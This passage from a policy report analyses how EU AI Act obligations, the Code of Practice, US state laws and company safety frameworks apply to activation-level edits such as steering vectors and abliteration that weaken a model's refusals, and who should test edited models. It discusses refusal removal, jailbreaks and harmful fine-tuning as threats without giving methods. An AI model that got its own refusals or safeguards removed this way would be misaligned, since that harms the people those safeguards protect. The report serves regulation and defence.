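A provider that edits its own model remains responsible for it. The guidelines count all work the provider does on the model after the main training run starts, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the lifecycle.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how to do this in more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but providers that do not sign must show the Commission that they comply in some other way. Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a report justifying why its systemic risks are acceptable. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification.

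The Code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities, in its propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways), or in what it has access to. Further training can cause such a change, but so can new tools or more computation while the model runs. An edit is therefore not exempt just because it involves no training. The Code also lists training a model to refuse certain requests as a safety measure, so an edit that weakens refusals can undermine part of the original justification.

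Timing matters as well. If a deliberate change triggers an update, the signatory must complete the update and a full risk assessment before it releases the changed model. A full assessment has four steps:

1. identify the systemic risks
2. analyse each one, including by evaluating the model
3. decide whether the risks are acceptable
4. if they are not, add safeguards and start again

The signatory can reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still valid. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the process goes far beyond current industry practice.

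The word "materially" is hard to apply to activation-level edits because a provider may not know that an edit has weakened refusals until it tests for this. If the edit has an unrelated aim, such as steering towards JSON, the provider may have no reason to test. The Code partly addresses this by requiring lighter evaluations at trigger points that each signatory chooses and justifies. Its suggested triggers include elapsed time, training compute and changes in user access. A provider could add "any change to activations" to its list, but the Code does not specifically require this.

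Its scope also leaves gaps. Signatories must always consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must look for other systemic risks too, but if an edit made a model slightly more willing to write scam messages, that might not count as a systemic risk.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when discussions are not enough.

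### A hospital that steers an open-weight model

The next table applies these rules to four cases.

| Who makes the edit | Which model | Duty to reassess risk under the rules for models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original provider | With systemic risk | Yes, if the edit materially undermines the earlier justification |
| Original provider | Without systemic risk | No, but the provider may have to update its documentation |
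| Another organisation | With systemic risk | Almost certainly not, because the edit uses too little compute |
| Another organisation | Without systemic risk | No |

The last row applies to a hospital that steers the eight-billion-weight model from the earlier example. The model's developer has no duty to evaluate it for systemic risk, and the hospital does not become its provider. These rules don't require anyone to test the edited model, even if patients use it.

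The hospital's product may also fall under the AI Act's separate rules for AI systems, which combine a model with other components such as a user interface. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk says that a substantial modification of a high-risk system can require a new conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. High-risk systems include some used in law enforcement or embedded in medical devices.

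This would be a better basis for retesting a refusal edit, because it depends on how people use the system rather than how much compute the edit took. But the duties have not started. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as law enforcement and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A general chatbot that answers patients' questions may not count as high-risk.

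Liability gives the hospital another reason to test. Hacker and Holweg (2026) argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that an organisation that substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and may be liable for defects. It would have a financial interest in finding faults before they affect patients, whether or not the AI Act requires a test.

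### US state laws and company frameworks

The Commission's criterion has no legal force in the United States, where California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 each have their own definitions. A developer needs to check whom each law covers, whether its definition of a modified model depends on training, and when its duties begin.

The same distinction matters for the frameworks that set out how companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind manage severe risks. A steering vector would not trigger a new assessment under a framework that requires one only after a certain amount of additional training, but it would under a framework that requires one whenever safeguards become less effective.

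METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, based its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on the EU Code and also on SB 53. A company that writes one framework for several jurisdictions could avoid uncertainty by stating that a change to activations counts as a change to the model.

### Should the original developer be responsible?

The original developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk should consider the possibility of abliteration before release. It knows the model best, usually has the most money and expertise, and can build safeguards into the weights before anyone else can edit them. Those safeguards then protect every later user. The Code already calls for safeguards that withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning, and it lists vulnerability to the removal of safeguards as a source of systemic risk.

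No developer can test every vector that others might add, at every strength and layer. The developer of an open-weight model also can't prevent unsafe edits or withdraw copies of the model that others have downloaded. If the law made the developer responsible for all edits, it might stop releasing weights, and courts and hospitals that need to run a model on their own machines would lose a useful option. Unlimited responsibility would be especially hard on small developers.

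### Should whoever makes the edit be responsible?

The editor knows the exact configuration and its purpose, can compare the edited and unedited models, and can decide not to use the edit. It is therefore the natural party to test a particular change.

The main objection to requiring a new evaluation after every edit is cost. A hospital could probably afford the full evaluation outlined earlier, but a student who builds hundreds of vectors for an experiment could not repeat it for each one. The AI Act avoids part of this problem by excluding models that are used only for research before they are placed on the market. A similar exemption for edits would let researchers skip the evaluation until they offered an edited model to others.

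Requiring editors to re-evaluate their models would also have little effect on people who remove safeguards deliberately. Someone who uploads an abliterated model under a false name is unlikely to evaluate it first, so the burden would fall mostly on organisations that already wanted to behave responsibly.

### Should the host be responsible?

A host can be a repository that stores models for download or a service that runs them for users. The case for responsibility is much stronger for the service, because it can see how people use the model, add filters and switch off an unsafe edit. If it lets customers steer a model, it also controls which vectors and strengths they can choose. The Commission's guidelines say that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or a customer has modified a model. This may favour holding such a service responsible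 when it is also the original provider.

A repository has less control over how models are used but can reach many anonymous uploaders at once. Under the guidelines, however, when a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the provider is the developer, not the repository. Testing every upload would be very expensive, so a repository required to do it might ban edited models altogether. That would hurt researchers, while determined users would move to another site.

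### Dividing the duty

Hacker and Holweg propose that the original developer test the base model with standard benchmarks and that the modifier test the adapted model in the setting where people will use it. Keeping the base version lets evaluators check whether a harmful answer comes from the original model or from the change. Steering suits this arrangement because an operator can switch the edit off and repeat the same prompt.

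Responsibility will sometimes be hard to divide between the developer and the editor. If a base model barely resists a jailbreak and a small edit removes the remaining resistance, both have contributed to the failure. If a rule held only the editor responsible, the developer would have little reason to make the base model more resistant.

Hacker and Holweg would decide which modifications count as substantial by combining a compute threshold with an examination of the likely consequences. This test would cover an edit that uses little compute but greatly increases risk. But it would be less predictable than a single number, and a small organisation might need legal advice to know whether its edit counted as substantial. They suggest simpler compliance options for small firms, but without reducing those firms' liability.

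A reasonable rule for refusal edits would make whoever offers the edited model to others responsible for testing it. That could be the original developer, a hospital or a hosting service. They could first run a short set of tests on direct requests and jailbreaks, then do a full evaluation only if the results were poor or the possible harm was severe. The original developer would publish its own test results so that editors did not have to start from nothing, and repositories would have to act on models that others had shown to be dangerous. The rule would not cover private edits or uploaders whom nobody can identify.
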